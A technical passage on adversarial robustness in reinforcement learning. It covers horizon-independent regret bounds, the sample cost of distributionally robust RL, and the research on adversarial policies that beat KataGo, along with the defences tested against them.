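
### Moving targets

In supervised learning, an image of a cat keeps its label throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the best action at one step can depend on how well the agent acts later, so it may change as the policy improves.

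Suppose a robot can take a detour worth 6 or cross a bridge worth 10. The crossing takes five steps, and any error ends in a fall worth 0. If attacks cause an error in 20% of the steps, the bridge is worth 10 × 0.8^5 = 3.3 on average, and the detour is better. If training reduces the error rate to 5%, the bridge is worth 7.7 on average and becomes the better choice. A robot that has learned to avoid the bridge may never collect the data to discover that crossing is now better.

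When a classifier is trained adversarially, the most harmful perturbation of each image also changes with the network, but the image's label stays the same and the training set still contains every image.

Learning can succeed even when its targets move. Exact value iteration converges, for example, although value estimates can diverge when function approximation is combined with data from another policy. Adversarial training in Hopper stopped the agent from learning in some experiments but not in others.

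### Conflicts between states

When an adversary can falsify observations, there may be no stationary policy that is best from every state. Robust classification has a similar problem. Suppose a cat's input is 0, a dog's is 1, and an adversary can shift either by 0.6. An input of 0.5 could come from either animal, so no deterministic classifier can label both correctly under every shift. The best classifier depends on how often each animal appears, just as the best policy under false observations depends on where episodes start.

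Fixing the distribution of starting states removes part of the problem, because in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy then has the highest worst-case return of all stationary policies. The worst-case return is the lowest of finitely many continuous functions of the policy's probabilities, so it has a maximum. The agent still faces two difficulties that a one-shot classifier does not. It cannot find this policy by choosing the best action separately for each observation, and a policy with memory may do better.

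Robust MDPs with independent transition sets do not have this conflict.

### Long horizons need not require more episodes

If errors always compounded, agents would need many more episodes to learn long tasks than short ones. The natural comparison for long tasks is the contextual bandit, which is an MDP with a horizon of 1. The agent observes a situation, takes one action, receives a reward and starts again. This resembles supervised prediction, except that the agent sees the reward only for the action it chose.

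In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), Zhang, Ji and Du compare the two problems for S states, A actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Jiang and Agarwal had asked in *Open Problem* (2018) whether the number of episodes needed must grow with the horizon H under suitable assumptions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured a lower bound proportional to H, and another group refuted it in 2020 with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only with powers of log H. That algorithm took exponential computing time.

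Zhang and colleagues then found an efficient algorithm. With probability at least 1−δ, its regret, the total loss over K episodes compared with the optimal policy, is at most of the order of

(√(SAK) + S²A) · polylog(SAHK/δ),

where polylog means a power of the logarithm. Any algorithm for contextual bandits has a regret of at least the order of √(SAK) in the worst case, so the long horizon adds little once K is large.

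Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed H entirely in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. Their regret bound is on the order of √(SAK) + S⁸A³, up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ. The table gives the number of episodes each result implies for an average loss of ε. The last column uses S = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

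| Result | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectured lower bound | SAH/ε² | 4 million for H = 1,000 |
| First refutation, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 26 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 8,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 64 billion |
| Lower bound for contextual bandits | SA/ε² | 4,000 |

The newest result settles a theoretical question, but its second term contains S⁸A³, which makes the guarantee much weaker at ordinary horizons than one with a few extra factors of log H. When H is 1,000, its natural logarithm is only about 7.

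A rough calculation shows why the horizon can cancel:

1. If K episodes of H steps cover all state-action pairs evenly, each pair has n = KH/(SA) samples.
2. Let v_h be the variance of the next state's value at step h. The estimate of its average then has a typical error of √(v_h/n).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors add up to at most √(H · Σv_h/n) over an episode.
4. Because the return lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, and the variances v_h add up to no more than this on average. Substituting for n gives a total error of at most ½√(SA/K).

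A longer episode therefore contains more errors but also more samples. The full proofs have to deal with states that the agent visits unevenly.

The cancellation occurs only if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Zhang and colleagues note that if they vary, the regret gains an unavoidable factor of √H, so achieving the same average loss takes about H times as many episodes. The limit on total reward also matters. If every step can give a reward of 1 and we want to lose at most 1 in total, we must set ε = 1/H in the normalised problem, and the main term becomes SAH².

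Beyond small tables, simple model-based algorithms can also learn offline with no dependence on the horizon if the class of possible transition models is finite, according to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025).

These theorems all concern learning in an environment that stays the same, with correct observations. They do not bound the damage from an attack on the finished policy. A robot that has learned the optimal policy for the cliff corridor still loses 90% of its return over 1,000 steps if an adversary causes a wrong action with probability 1% at each step.

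### How many samples a robust policy needs

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether learning a policy that is robust to changed transitions takes more data than learning an ordinary one. They assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action under the expected transitions. The learner has to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, when each transition distribution can vary independently within a distance σ of the expected one.

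The answer depends on how we measure that distance. For total variation distance, the necessary number of samples is of the order of

SA/((1−γ)² · max{1−γ, σ} · ε²),

while an ordinary MDP needs SA/((1−γ)³ε²). The robust problem therefore never needs more samples, apart from constants and logarithms. For the χ² divergence, which sums the squared relative changes in probability, weighted by the original probabilities, the robust problem can need many more. With γ = 0.99, and in units of SA/ε², the requirements are:

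| Allowed change in transitions | Samples |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation distance 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation distance 0.1 | 100,000 |
| χ² divergence 1 | 100,000,000 |

Total variation makes learning easier because it brings the values of different states closer together. At every step, nature can move a probability of σ to the worst state. A good state can therefore be better than the worst one only by the reward the agent collects before it ends up there, which is at most about 1/σ. With σ = 0.1, that limit is 10, compared with 100 in an ordinary MDP. At the same σ, a cell of the cliff corridor is worth only 9.2. The learner needs fewer samples partly because the returns are smaller.

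The χ² divergence has the opposite effect on rare events. Suppose the expected probability of a fall is p. A χ² limit of σ lets nature raise it to p + √(σp(1−p)). With σ = 1:

| Expected probability of a fall | Worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0204 |

The learner has to distinguish between tiny probabilities because the worst case magnifies their differences. Telling whether a fall has probability 0 or 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 samples of that action. Under total variation, the worst case instead adds the same σ to each probability, so the difference stays 0.0001.

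Shi and colleagues compare robust reinforcement learning with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with supervised learning. But their formulas show how the horizon affects the number of samples robust learning needs relative to ordinary learning. Under χ² with σ near 1, robust learning needs 1/(1−γ) times as many samples, so this ratio grows with the horizon. Under total variation, a longer horizon never increases the ratio. For intermediate and very large χ² limits, their upper and lower bounds differ by powers of the effective horizon.

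### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network and searches through possible sequences of moves. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best humans.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights, and they could make only legal moves. KataGo was part of each adversary's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning could find its weaknesses. Training the adversaries took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

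In the most successful attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring while KataGo fails to respond to the danger. Otherwise, the adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts can use the same strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to beat them. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three. In the table, "search" means the number of search steps the defender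 takes per move.

| Defence | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | 10 million | 72% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
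| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks KataGo had already faced. After each of the nine rounds, it quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time when it searched enough. But small changes in the shape of the ring, which hardly matter to a human, defeated it again. Training the new adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

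KataGo's main weakness seems to be a prediction error, since its network misjudges whether a ring of stones is safe. A classifier trained on the same positions might make the same mistake, but the mistake would matter little if such positions were rare in the test set, whereas a Go opponent can create them in game after game. Several other explanations for weak robustness do not apply to KataGo. It always sees the true board, its average play is excellent, and a policy with the best possible worst-case result exists, although nobody can compute it for a game of this size.

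The results are weaker evidence about the effect of a long horizon, because nobody varied the length of the game while keeping the rest fixed. Search provides some protection that a one-shot classifier lacks, since adversaries win less often against deeper search, but it can also hide a weakness without removing it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so generating varied attacks with less computing power could help a lot. They also suggest maintaining a population of different opponents during training, because self-play may never explore the positions an adversary would seek out.

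### Why Go results and image results cannot be compared directly

Researchers usually measure an image classifier's robustness by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly after an attack within a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as somewhat effective for image classifiers, though it takes a lot of computation. They note that even state-of-the-art classifiers remain vulnerable.

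Measured accuracy depends on the attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tested defences against attacks of 10 to 500 steps and found that some weakened sharply as the attacks became more informative. A new method, HICAT, stayed more accurate than the others after 200 steps. A short attack could therefore have made the weaker defences look better than they were.

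Image defences have also repeatedly succeeded and then failed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes how adversarial training countered single-step attacks, after which researchers developed multi-step ones, and how later defences also faced new attacks. The failure of KataGo's defences against new adversaries is therefore not, by itself, evidence that robust reinforcement learning is harder.

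Robust accuracy is measured per decision and a win rate per game, so a classifier with 70% robust accuracy is not necessarily more robust than a Go program that wins 44% of its games against an adversary. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would label ten images in a row correctly only 2.8% of the time. If the Go program had to get all of 150 moves right to win, and its errors were also independent, a 44% win rate would mean that it got each move right 99.5% of the time. Real games do not fit this assumption exactly, because some mistakes are harmless and others are decisive.

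The adversaries also have different powers. An attack on an image must usually stay within a small distance of the original so that the correct label does not change. A Go adversary can create any position that legal play allows, and the correct move changes with the position. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness by other criteria, such as whether KataGo makes game-losing blunders that a human would avoid and how much computing power it takes to train a successful adversary.

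A fairer experiment would use the same network and perturbation limit for both tests. Researchers could first run a supervised test, measuring how often an attack changes the network's action on a fixed set of recorded states. They could then let the network act under the same attack and measure how much return it loses. Repeating this in versions of a task with different horizons, with and without a way to recover, would separate the network's sensitivity from the effect of acting many times in a row.

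### What is proved and what is only observed

| Possible difficulty | Evidence in reinforcement learning | Closest case in supervised learning |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs more than its own step | Proved for the worst case; false where each error has a small, fixed price | A transcript that must be completely correct |
| Errors change later inputs | True of any MDP whose actions affect its states; feedback can enlarge or correct errors | A model that reads its own outputs |
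| An adversary steers the agent to weak states | Strong experimental evidence, especially in Go | An adversary that can choose any input |
| Training targets move | Some algorithms provably diverge; mixed experimental results for adversarial training | Perturbed images that change with the network |
| No policy is best from every state | Proved for false observations; false for robust MDPs with independent transition sets | Two classes that an adversary can make look alike |
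| Long tasks need more episodes | False, apart from logarithms, for small MDPs with fixed transitions and bounded total reward | Contextual bandits, as the one-step case |
| Robust policies need more samples | True for some χ² limits, false for total variation | No direct comparison in these results |

Some of the apparent difficulty comes from loose bounds. In the behaviour cloning example with a million candidate policies, the newer bound on the loss is about a hundredth of the older one, for the same algorithm and task. The general bound for perturbed observations is also loose wherever the agent can recover without losing much reward.

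In the cliff corridor, by contrast, the large losses can actually occur, so no proof can rule them out. A tighter guarantee therefore has to use a fact about the task, such as how quickly the agent can recover or how far an adversary can lead it.
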